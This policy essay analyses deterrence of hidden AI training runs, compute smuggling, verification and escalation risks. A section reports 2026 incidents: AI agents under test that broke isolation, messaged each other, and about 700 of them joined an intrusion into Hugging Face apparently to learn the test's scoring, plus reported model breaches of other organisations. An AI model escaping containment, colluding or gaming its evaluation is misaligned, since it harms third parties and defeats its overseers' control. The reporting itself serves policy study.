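A record of past decisions would build trust only slowly, because there are few frontier runs. Suppose both sides expect about one eligible run in ten to meet an honest objection, and Beijing refuses three of the first ten. An honest key holder would refuse three or more about 7 per cent of the time. Washington would have grounds for suspicion but no proof, and because each run takes several months, it might wait years for the next ten.

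## Undeclared compute and runs below the threshold

In the disputes described so far, both governments know about the run. A state can also try to avoid a refusal or an attack by hiding the run from its rival. It can train on chips it never registered, or on registered chips it claims to be using for something else. It can divide a run among several sites so that none of them looks big enough to matter. Or it can stay below the agreed FLOP threshold and use better training methods to get more out of the compute it is allowed.

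| Gap | What a key does | What a sabotage threat does | What the rival must know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips never registered | Nothing, unless the chips left the factory with a lock | Can reach the chips once someone has found them | That the chips exist, and where they are |
| Registered chips used for an undeclared purpose | Stops the run, if the lock can recognise it | Can reach the chips at a known address | What the chips are computing |
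| A run split across sites | Stops the run if every site has locks that share their records | Has to disable most of the sites | Which sites are working together |
| A run below the threshold | Nothing, because the run needs no licence | Still applies, since the attacker chooses its own red line | What the finished model will be able to do |

### Chips missing from the register

The smuggling of chips into China gives the best evidence of how many AI chips can go missing. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and several researchers have estimated how many got through anyway. They count chips in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the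 end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of all the AI compute in China.

Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. Its researchers first added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then guessed what share of smuggling comes to light. They allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, drawing partly on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A known 300,000 would imply a total of 375,000 if 80 per cent comes to light, and 3 million if only 10 per cent does. Epoch AI also discounts allegations that may be false or exaggerated, which lowers both totals. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. The two methods gave medians of about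 530,000 and 700,000.

Other estimates are similar. The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI used part of CNAS's method.

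Smuggled chips can be sold legally inside China, and dealers advertise them, so Beijing could enter them in a register if it chose to. But Washington could not check the entries. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute, the total is about 2 million, and a secret cluster of 10,000 H100s would be half of one per cent of that total. The gap between the top and bottom of Epoch AI's range is about 130 times the size of that cluster.

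Sales and customs records can narrow the range of estimates for undeclared compute. Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China in 2024 and 2025, while China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this discrepancy as consistent with large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI also cites a Bloomberg report that a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Missing chips don't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of these reached China.

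Other records identify particular buyers. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026. Suppliers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. This evidence is firm but covers only a tiny part of the trade. American investigators have also put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). They track only shipments already under investigation and usually hide the trackers in the packaging, so a tracker can show where the box went but not where the servers were eventually used.

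Chips made in China are harder to count because no foreign company has the sales records, though the quantities are still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. Huawei's output may not fall even if its share does, because Nvidia's production is growing. For every million H100-equivalents Nvidia makes, 4 per cent would be 40,000, enough for four clusters of the size above.

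In the longer term, much depends on whether China can build its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch the smallest circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) cited a Reuters investigation, which found that a group of former ASML engineers had built a prototype in China using parts from older ASML machines. A prototype is far from a production line, but a factory equipped with Chinese machines would be outside the supply chain that foreign governments can now watch.

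China would have a similar problem with American chips, because the records belong to Nvidia, its customers and its Taiwanese manufacturer, and China has no right to see them. A mutual veto would give China access to these records, which it would have to steal under MAIM.

Even a small untraced share of chips could be a lot of compute. *Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes the United States and China inspecting each other's data centres. The group thinks the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario's text. A reader's comment under the group's *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute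 (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1.5 per cent would be 330,000. Used together, that many could complete the Californian run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 88 days.

The AI Futures Project still expects a hidden project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the declared projects would have vastly more compute for research. Its plan lets declared compute grow while tightly limiting improvements in algorithms, on the grounds that ideas, unlike chips, leak to secret projects. This forecast holds only if the declared projects stay far ahead and the limits on algorithms work.

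### Finding a hidden data centre

Suppose that a state puts 10,000 unregistered H100s in one building and wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each chip, the run takes

10²⁶ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 289 days. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third, it takes about 96 days.

This cluster is a tenth the size of the Californian one, so it is close to the smallest that intelligence services can probably find. The chips draw about 7 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment might double that. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres, which cost billions of dollars, are too big and hot to put underground easily. But 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million at the 2025 price, and an ordinary commercial data centre could use as much power as this cluster.

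Satellites are good at finding large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI estimates the capacity of American data centres from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and satellite or aerial pictures of cooling equipment. These sources have to be combined with care. xAI installed turbines across the state border in Mississippi to start powering its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, so a search of Tennessee's permits alone would have missed them. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite pictures as an independent check because permits and company announcements aren't reliable enough by themselves. A secret military site would have no permits or announcements. Cooling equipment indicates roughly how much heat a building produces, but not whether the heat comes from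 AI training or from storing photographs.

Inspectors could settle that question if they were allowed in. In a post on states that refuse to join its proposed agreement, MIRI describes inspections within 24 hours of a credible concern. A day is probably quick enough, because removing 1,250 eight-chip servers and their cooling would leave obvious traces. The weakness is that the MIRI draft lets the suspected state block a surprise inspection. MAIM gives states no right to inspect at all, although refusing an inspection might make the rival more suspicious.

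Whistleblowers can reveal what a building is for. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so intelligence services could notice if a group of them disappeared from public view. MIRI also proposes asylum for people who report violations. If a hidden project employs 200 people who understand its purpose, and each independently has a one in 200 chance of reporting it during the run, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to one in 2,000, the chance of any report falls to just under 10 per cent. Whistleblowing is therefore likely to work better in the United States than in China, where the government faces far fewer legal limits on watching its own people.

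Spies face the same imbalance, and they also need time to find the project before they can learn anything about it. If China needs 180 days to find the hidden cluster and 30 more to decide what to do, a 289-day run would still have 79 days left when China acts. A 96-day run would have ended 114 days earlier, and the finished model may already exist in several copies.

A key has no effect on this cluster, however early China finds it, because the chips have no locks. China could refuse to sign licences for declared American runs until the site closed, but that would be retaliation against other projects. Locks fitted at the factory would help with later generations of chips, since even a smuggled chip would need a licence for a large run, but they would not affect the millions of chips already sold without them.

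### What registered chips are computing

Declaring a chip's location does not show what the chip is being used for. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider unilateral methods such as spying and satellite pictures useful for learning the broad shape of a rival's activities, including its investments in compute and power. They do not think these methods can reliably reveal in detail what the computers are calculating. This seriously limits MAIM, because its red line is a kind of research rather than a kind of building. ChinaTalk similarly argues that the US government currently lacks the customer information it would need to know how China uses its compute.

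States could learn more if they cooperated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests fitting existing data centres with tamper-detecting power meters and monitors that measure traffic between chips. Training usually needs more of that traffic than answering customers' questions does, so the measurements would help tell the two apart, but they would not show which model the chips were training or how capable it was. The locks described earlier could do more by keeping their own count of the computation, but experts disagree about whether anyone can make such hardware secure enough for rival states. The Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility. Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic, judging that states could not verify rules for data-centre computations if they introduced them today, but could after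 five years of serious effort.

If inspectors rerun *n* randomly chosen pieces of the declared work and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 3/*n* of that work breaks the rules. With 300 clean checks, that limit is about 1 per cent. For the Californian cluster, 1 per cent of the output over 289 days is 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the largest run that the MIRI draft ordinarily allows. Ten thousand clean checks would lower the limit to 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The method covers only work that the owner has recorded, so inspectors would also need meters or locks to make sure the record was complete.

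The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that a developer can also get around controls that depend on a chip's location by renting capacity in another country. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude such rentals, which were generally legal for Chinese customers when Epoch published the figures. If a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia, for example, a veto on its runs there would require locks in the Malaysian data centre, and Malaysia would have to agree to them. Under MAIM, an American attack on the same run would hit a third country.

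### A run split across several sites

Distributed training reduces the need to keep all the chips close together. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their copies only occasionally, so they can use much slower connections. Harack and colleagues assume that this will work for large models with very little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification must cover small data centres as well as big ones. Their assumption is deliberately pessimistic and does not measure what developers could already do.

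The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s outside its monitored sites. One such cluster would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where a training run needs approval, and about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where it is banned. A single cluster poses almost no risk, but 625 of them have 10,000 chips, as many as the hidden cluster. The limit on cluster size therefore gives less protection as distributed training makes it easier to use many small clusters together.

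Splitting a hidden training run across several sites can make a rival more likely to find at least one site but less likely to find a large share of the chips. Suppose that a rival has an 80 per cent chance of finding a single site with 10,000 chips before the run ends, but only a 20 per cent chance of finding each of ten sites with 1,000 chips. If the chances are independent, the rival has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten sites, but only about a 3 per cent chance of finding five or more.

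Finding one undeclared site may be enough to trigger a response under a mutual veto, because an undeclared cluster is a breach whatever it is computing. China could suspend its own obligations or stop signing American licences. A saboteur who finds two of the ten sites and destroys them at the start only lengthens the run from 289 days to about 360. The assumption that each site is discovered independently probably understates the cheat's risk, since the sites would share staff, suppliers and data connections that could lead investigators from one to the next. Even so, deterrence by denial requires finding most of the hardware.

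If all the sites have locks, each lock can send its count of the computation used along with the partly trained model, so that the total covers the whole run. A site without a lock sends its results with no record of the computation behind them, so the total leaves that computation out. The other locks could reject such results, but only if they could detect that the results were part of a training run.

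### Runs that need less compute

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The MIRI draft's assumption that the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year is close to the middle of that range.

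Across this range, the hidden cluster would need very different amounts of time to match what 10²⁶ FLOP can achieve at the start, as the following table shows.

| How fast the necessary compute falls | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 289 days | 289 days | 289 days |
| Halves every 14 months | 160 days | 88 days | 49 days |
| Halves every 8 months | 102 days | 36 days | 13 days |
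| Falls by two-thirds a year | 96 days | 32 days | 11 days |
| Halves every 5 months | 55 days | 10 days | 2 days |

Some evidence suggests that the faster rates are too high for small projects. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues re-examined the gains and concluded that most of them came from methods that work best at large scale, and that progress for small models had been much slower. But both studies cover the years up to 2023, and METR's later work at Anthropic found models improving at nearly twice the earlier rate without faster growth in training compute. If AI is speeding up the search for better algorithms, historical averages may underestimate future progress.

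The danger also depends on what the rival fears. If it fears being overtaken, better algorithms matter less, because the declared projects can use them too. The compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months over the past decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, so a hidden cluster of fixed size would keep falling behind. If the rival fears that any model above a certain level of ability could escape control, the hidden cluster needs only to reach that level, and better algorithms bring it closer every year. A mutual veto that froze the declared projects would stop them from pulling ahead, while better algorithms would still make the hidden cluster more capable. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms as well as large training runs. Research is harder to police than chips because researchers can keep ideas in their heads.

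Training FLOP are also becoming a poorer measure of what a model can do. *The H20 Problem*, a report by the Washington think tank IFP, explains that running a trained model, known as inference, has become an important part of developing the next one. Developers use inference to write training data and to do reinforcement learning, where most of the computation may go into the model's attempts at problems.

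A rough calculation shows how much a limit could miss. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for learning from one. Suppose that the earlier model with 400 billion parameters writes 50 trillion tokens of attempted solutions, and its developer then trains it on the best tenth. Writing them takes

2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

while learning from the selected tokens takes

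6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A rule that counted only the learning would cover less than a quarter of the computation. The total is larger than the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for the model's original training.

The two governments could also count the attempts, but then they would have to decide which ordinary uses of a model contribute to the next one. A company might serve customers for months and later train on the best conversations. Inference also improves results after training, since a model can spend longer on each problem and many copies can work on it at once. A run that stays below the threshold may therefore produce a system that performs like a much larger one. Naci Cankaya, in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, expects that checking only a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, will not be enough.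 An agreement would also need checks on samples of the actual work.

MAIM is less exposed to this problem in principle, because a state that relies on sabotage can object to any project it finds threatening, even one that uses little training compute. In practice, the state would need to know that the project was threatening. A small run attracts less attention, and if its developer claims the model is harmless, a foreign government has no agreed way to check.

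### Whether a state can deter what it cannot see

In an essay for AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that this lack of visibility undermines MAIM as a whole. A state that relies on sabotage can attack a harmless project by mistake. For example, it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think this is a race to superintelligence. It can also miss a dangerous project if the important advance is a new model design, which satellites can't photograph.

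Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. Chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, since algorithms and data also matter. Progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence services to follow. Development takes place at many companies and sites, at least a dozen of them American by his count. And spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to steal from it, so each side has reason to resist being watched and may spread false information to make its project look less advanced.

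His main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 by doing well with much less infrastructure than its American competitors. This is good evidence that a government can overlook an important advance, but weaker evidence about secret projects, because DeepSeek had published a technical report on the underlying model a few weeks earlier. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* expresses the same general doubt as Arnold, and lists the difficulty of seeing a rival approach the critical threshold among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons.

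Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold, as they do to their other critics, that every race to superintelligence has this problem. Abandoning MAIM would not give either government a better view of its rival. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. They think MAIM's talks, inspections and graduated responses would make mistakes less likely than in an unmanaged race.

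This answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but Arnold's objection doesn't depend on that charge. A state can race while knowing little about its rival, but it can't reliably deter a project it doesn't know about. If a developer believes its hidden site has a 70 per cent chance of going unnoticed, it will put the chance of being stopped at no more than 30 per cent, however severe the threat. That is well below the 80 per cent that a threat's chance of success had to exceed in the earlier example to make racing not worth the risk.

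Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted verification to help in the far future, when AI development may need less centralisation or less compute. Arnold also doubts that this help will arrive in time, because the tools do not yet exist and AI may pass critical thresholds before they do. The same criticism applies to a mutual veto, whose more ambitious forms of verification also need years of work. The veto's advantage is that its members would have agreed to start with inspectors and declared inventories, which need no new technology.

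### Declarations and the incentive to hide

Declared inventories make hidden sites easier to find, mainly because investigators can check other evidence against them. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. International inspectors took samples whose chemistry did not match that declaration, which suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times.

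Checking for undeclared chips is mostly accounting. The number manufactured, minus those exported or destroyed, should match the number in the register. To expose a missing cluster of 10,000 H100s among China's 2 million H100-equivalents, the accounts would have to be accurate to within 0.5%. That may be feasible for new chips if they have serial numbers and there are inspectors at the factory. It is very unlikely for chips that passed through smugglers and shell companies, so an inventory would probably take years to become precise enough.

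A register also narrows the search for undeclared sites. If every large AI data centre must be listed, analysts can concentrate on unlisted buildings that use a lot of power. Under the agreement, an unlisted large AI data centre is itself a violation, so the rival does not have to prove what kind of model is inside.

A government that expects its visible sites to be bombed, by contrast, has a reason to build its next ones in secret, as Iraq's conduct after the Osirak strike suggests. Declaring a site could also help an attacker choose targets. But hiding is expensive, because a secret project gives up the best locations and suppliers, may have to use smaller sites, and can't openly recruit staff or sell its services. Leading American companies depend on investors and customers, so they would find it very hard to operate in secret. A government project using diverted chips could hide more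 easily, and cheaper training would make hiding easier still.

A mutual veto gives states less reason to hide compute or runs if honest declarations normally lead to licences, but it also creates a new motive to hide them. In *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 per cent chance that a covert project would stay hidden and advance fast enough to win, and concludes that China would have no reason to try. One reader objected that China might not be aiming to win. If the agreement slowed the United States, China would benefit from signing it, and a secret project would be a bonus even if it never caught up. The objection leaves out what China would lose if the United States found the project and resumed its own frontier runs, but it does mean that a low chance of winning is not enough to rule out cheating. Discovery also has to be likely, and the resulting loss has to outweigh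 whatever the hidden chips can produce before then.

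## How each arrangement could lead to conflict

A state that expects its rival to hide compute may mistakenly think it has found a secret project. In a sabotage standoff, that mistake could lead straight to an attack. Under a mutual veto, the state would more likely refuse a licence or demand an inspection, although a dispute over either could also grow into a crisis.

### False alarms

Suppose that one in fifty large AI projects is really a race to superintelligence. A rival's intelligence service recognises nine out of ten of these races, but it also raises the alarm over one in twenty harmless projects. Among 1,000 projects, it raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Only about 27 per cent of its alarms are correct, even though the service is fairly accurate, because harmless projects are so much more common than races.

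Inspections could interrupt this path. If inspectors as accurate as the spies visit every suspected site, and make their mistakes independently of the spies, they confirm about 16 of the 18 real races and two or three of the 49 harmless projects. The share of correct alarms rises to 87 per cent. But the inspectors have to get in before the suspicious state decides it can't wait, and a developer who has fooled the spies may also fool the inspectors.

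MAIM's escalation ladder reduces the harm from a false alarm, because a mistaken cyberattack does less damage than a mistaken missile strike. It does not make false alarms rarer, and it could make mistaken attacks more common, since a state needs less certainty to launch a cyberattack than a missile strike.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how the worst case might happen. A state wrongly believes that its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has started hiding its frontier work, and considers firing missiles at the building. The paper also points out that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers in both countries already believe in it, and some of them may not. In a well-known example from nuclear history, an American spy plane taking air samples near the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace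 on 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it.

### An ordinary failure taken for an attack

Hardware in large clusters fails often. If each of the 100,000 chips in the Californian example fails once in 50,000 hours on average, the data centre averages two failures an hour and nearly 14,000 over the 289-day run. Engineers would replace most of the parts as routine maintenance, but they might suspect Chinese sabotage if the whole run stalled for no clear reason a week after Beijing had objected to it.

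A credible threat makes this mistake more likely. The more firmly American officials believe that China would sabotage a run, the more readily they will blame China for a fault. Washington could ask about the fault through the new incident channel, but it would learn little from a denial, because a government that had secretly sabotaged the run would deny it too.

The owner can reduce the danger by keeping good records and waiting for an investigation. Waiting is easier for the owner than for a state that fears a rival's project, because the damage has already happened and retaliation will work just as well next month. Waiting becomes harder if the owner expects another attack.

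### Intrusions that no government ordered

Some attacks are real but not carried out by a state. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents were probably responsible.

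METR published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

There have been other such cases. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026).

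If the agents had broken into a Chinese AI company instead, investigators in Beijing might have traced the intrusion to an American company's computers within days. They would still have needed to know whether anyone had directed the agents and, if so, whether that person was working for the US government. The records that could settle this would have been in California. The scale of the attack would have misled the investigators, because 700 coordinated attackers look like a state operation. The US government would have truthfully denied involvement, but the investigators could not have told from the denial that it was true.

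The July breach was also easier to attribute than an intrusion between rivals would be. Both companies were American, OpenAI admitted what had happened, and outside investigators could study the agents' behaviour. Even so, METR's findings came out about six weeks after the attack. An American company that opened its records to Chinese investigators would expose its security weaknesses and perhaps its research, so it would probably be slower to cooperate.

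Hendrycks and Khoja argue that untraceable sabotage can deter a project. Even if they are right, attribution still matters for keeping an incident from growing into a war, because the victim has to know whom to hold responsible and whether the incident was an accident or the first step in an escalation. A government could also exploit the confusion by ordering an intrusion and blaming escaped AI agents.

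The two states could agree to give an accused government time to question its own companies before the victim responds. In July, OpenAI needed more than three days but no more than a week after Hugging Face's announcement to identify its agents. But a one-week delay would also give a guilty government another week to finish its attack.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

In two wars during 2026, governments attacked data centres with drones and missiles. The United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran on 28 February. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two facilities in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and damaged another in Bahrain. It was unclear at the time whether Iran had aimed at them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). Iran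 soon made its intentions clearer by publishing a list of 29 technology sites that it planned to strike.

American and Israeli forces attacked data centres too. On 11 March they hit the Tehran data centre of Bank Sepah, which pays much of Iran's military, according to Newsit's *ΗΠΑ-Ισραήλ* (2026). In early April a strike damaged a data centre at Sharif University that supports Iran's AI platform, according to News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026), which cited Iranian media. Iran hit Amazon's site in Bahrain again on 21 July. By early August, CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) counted at least five data centres in the region that Iran or the United States had attacked.

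In September, Russia struck several commercial data centres in Kyiv. Its defence ministry said some of them served Ukraine's armed forces, according to RTVI's *Скорбная Data*, a Russian report on the attacks. Ukraine retaliated in early October by hitting three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex, and then one that Russia's largest bank was building. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that the Yandex sites housed three supercomputers with American-designed AI chips, which Russia will struggle to replace.

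Attacks on data centres can do permanent damage. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September AWS said it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, many using backups. The Ukrainian company MiroHost lost its Kyiv data centre on 23 September, but only about one customer in twenty suffered because the company had reserved computers in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, according to *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A developer could protect a model by storing copies elsewhere, but it would still lose the chips.

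These attacks took place in wars that had already begun, and nobody was trying to stop a superintelligence, so we can't tell from them whether a strike on a data centre would start a war between the United States and China. They do weaken the argument that governments would find such a strike unthinkable. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026), the military historian Phillips O'Brien expects states to attack data centres even in conflicts short of war. That is a forecast, but many of these buildings have few people inside, which may make the decision to attack easier.

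### Attacks that spread, and retaliation elsewhere

The March strikes disrupted banks, ride-hailing and payment services across the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). After the October strikes, Russians had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around. The harm spread because data centres serve many customers. Two of the three Yandex sites combined AI computing with everyday cloud services, and the Sharif site supported thousands of services besides the AI platform.

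MAIM's proponents want to separate threatening projects from ordinary services. This separation would interrupt this path to conflict if the training chips had their own building, network and power supply. Putting the building in a desert would save lives, but it would not protect a payment system that ran on the same computers. Cyberattacks can also spread between organisations. In 2017 NotPetya, malware that Western governments blame on Russian military intelligence, spread far beyond Ukraine and caused about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate.

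The victim's choice of target may widen the conflict further. Ukraine answered attacks on its data centres by attacking Russian ones, but Iran threatened to retaliate against a different kind of target. On 3 April a general in its Revolutionary Guard said Iran would destroy OpenAI's planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. An American government that had lost a training run might likewise attack whatever it could reach, such as a Chinese chip factory, and China might respond by attacking satellites or ports.

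Retaliation can escalate even when each side considers its own replies proportionate. Suppose each state values its own losses 30 per cent more than its rival values them, and always replies with what it considers an equal blow. The sixth reply will be nearly five times (1.3⁶) as large as the first blow.

The two governments could slow this down by telling each other in advance what they would regard as an equal response. Hendrycks and colleagues hope a clear escalation ladder would do this, but their own ladder ends in attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Explaining the ladder in advance warns the rival that the dispute could lead to such attacks, but doesn't stop either side from carrying them out.

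### Pressure to strike before hardening

A state that suspects its rival of racing would usually like to wait for better evidence. Hardening can make waiting too risky. Suppose that there is an even chance that a project is dangerous, that it would do harm of 100 if it were, and that an attack costs 20 and has a 60 per cent chance of success. Attacking now is worth

0.5 × 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 10.

If the state waits until it knows whether the project is dangerous, it pays for an attack only in the half of cases where it needs one. Waiting is then worth

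0.5 × (0.6 × 100 − 20) = 20,

so the state does better to wait. But if the rival is building a bunker that will cut the chance of success to 20 per cent, waiting is worth

0.5 × (0.2 × 100 − 20) = 0,

and the state does better to attack at once. The project is no more dangerous than before. With these numbers, the state prefers to attack now if hardening will bring the chance of success below 40 per cent.

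This is why MAIM's proponents ask states not to harden their projects drastically. The wars of 2026 have made that request harder to accept. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that officials in the Emirates have discussed building data centres underground and installing drone defences nearby. They are worried about Iran, but a bunker that protects American chips from Iranian drones also makes those chips harder for China to attack.

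Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a frontier project might use so many AIs to fix its own software flaws that cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, leaving rivals with only missiles to deter it. Even if other states could still get in, a rival that lacked the skill would have to choose between a physical attack and accepting the project. Inspections could reassure that rival if the project was harmless, but if they revealed a dangerous project, the rival would still be unable to stop it with cyberattacks or covert sabotage.

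### How a refused licence could start a crisis

When Beijing refuses a licence under a mutual veto, the Californian company's chips stop working on the training run, but nobody damages them. The company knows who refused, and it can resume from its last saved copy as soon as both governments sign. If chips worth $3.1 billion last five years, each idle day wastes about $1.7 million of their value and each idle month about $51 million, not counting staff and lost business. Destroying the chips would cost about sixty times as much as a month's refusal, and replacements might take many months to arrive.

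The American government might still regard the refusal as a serious threat. If it believed China was six months behind, a six-month deadlock could erase its lead while Chinese runs continued. An American president would also have to explain to voters why a Chinese official could stop an American company. Either government could refuse licences as leverage in an unrelated dispute, such as one over tariffs or Taiwan.

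Washington's obvious response would be to refuse Chinese licences. Frontier training runs in both countries would then stop without any physical damage, and a government that mainly feared losing control of AI might be content with that. But the state with more undeclared compute would gain from every week of the deadlock, and each would suspect the other of having more. Each could also try to unlock the thousands of locked chips on its own territory.

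#### Accidental lapses

Washington could mistake a breakdown in Beijing's signing system for a refusal to sign, but it could check whether Chinese runs had stopped too. Every covered run needs both signatures, so a breakdown would halt runs in both countries, while a deliberate refusal would normally halt only American ones. This test is weaker if China has no important run under way. It also can't distinguish a breakdown from an attack on the signing system, and after the intrusions of 2026, Washington could not assume that a government was behind such an attack. Licences that overlap by a few days would give engineers time to repair the system before any chips stopped.

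#### Sudden withdrawal

If the United States left the agreement, China would lose its veto and its inspectors, and it would have to assume that American developers were about to train as fast as they could. The two states would return to a sabotage standoff, but each would now have a list of the other's declared data centres. Washington would know that the list made an attack easier and would want to move its chips or protect them better, which could push Beijing towards striking first.

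A notice period interrupts this path to conflict if the locks and inspections stay in force until it ends. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002. Russia objected and abandoned a different arms treaty in response. This reaction was mild, but missile defences take many years to build, while an AI developer could finish a large training run within months of leaving.

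#### Disputed violations

Ordinary equipment failures can look like cheating. If each of 100,000 security devices at one site has a one in 10,000 chance of failing to send its weekly report, the rival would see about ten missing reports a week from that site alone. It can't treat every missing report as a breach, so the two governments would need to agree on how many are acceptable, and a careful cheater would keep the number below that limit.

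Governments can argue over a violation for years without violence. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that appeared to break the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet government denied the violation until 1989, and the two sides kept talking throughout. The radar was unfinished and so not an urgent danger, but a hidden AI training run could be over before the two governments agreed on what to inspect.

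#### Breakout

If a host state removes the locks, or a rival discovers a hidden cluster late in its training run, the rival has to accept the result or use force. This is much the same decision it would face under MAIM. It has clearer evidence of a breach, but the other state has chosen the moment and has probably prepared its defences. If the rival neglected its sabotage plans while it relied on the key, it would also have to improvise an attack, which would be more likely to fail or hit something else.

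### Whether the danger comes from the race itself

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race to superintelligence for most of the dangers that critics attribute to MAIM. They think the alternative to MAIM is an opaque, heavily hardened race that would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. They don't expect MAIM to last indefinitely. They want it to prevent the most destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify better.

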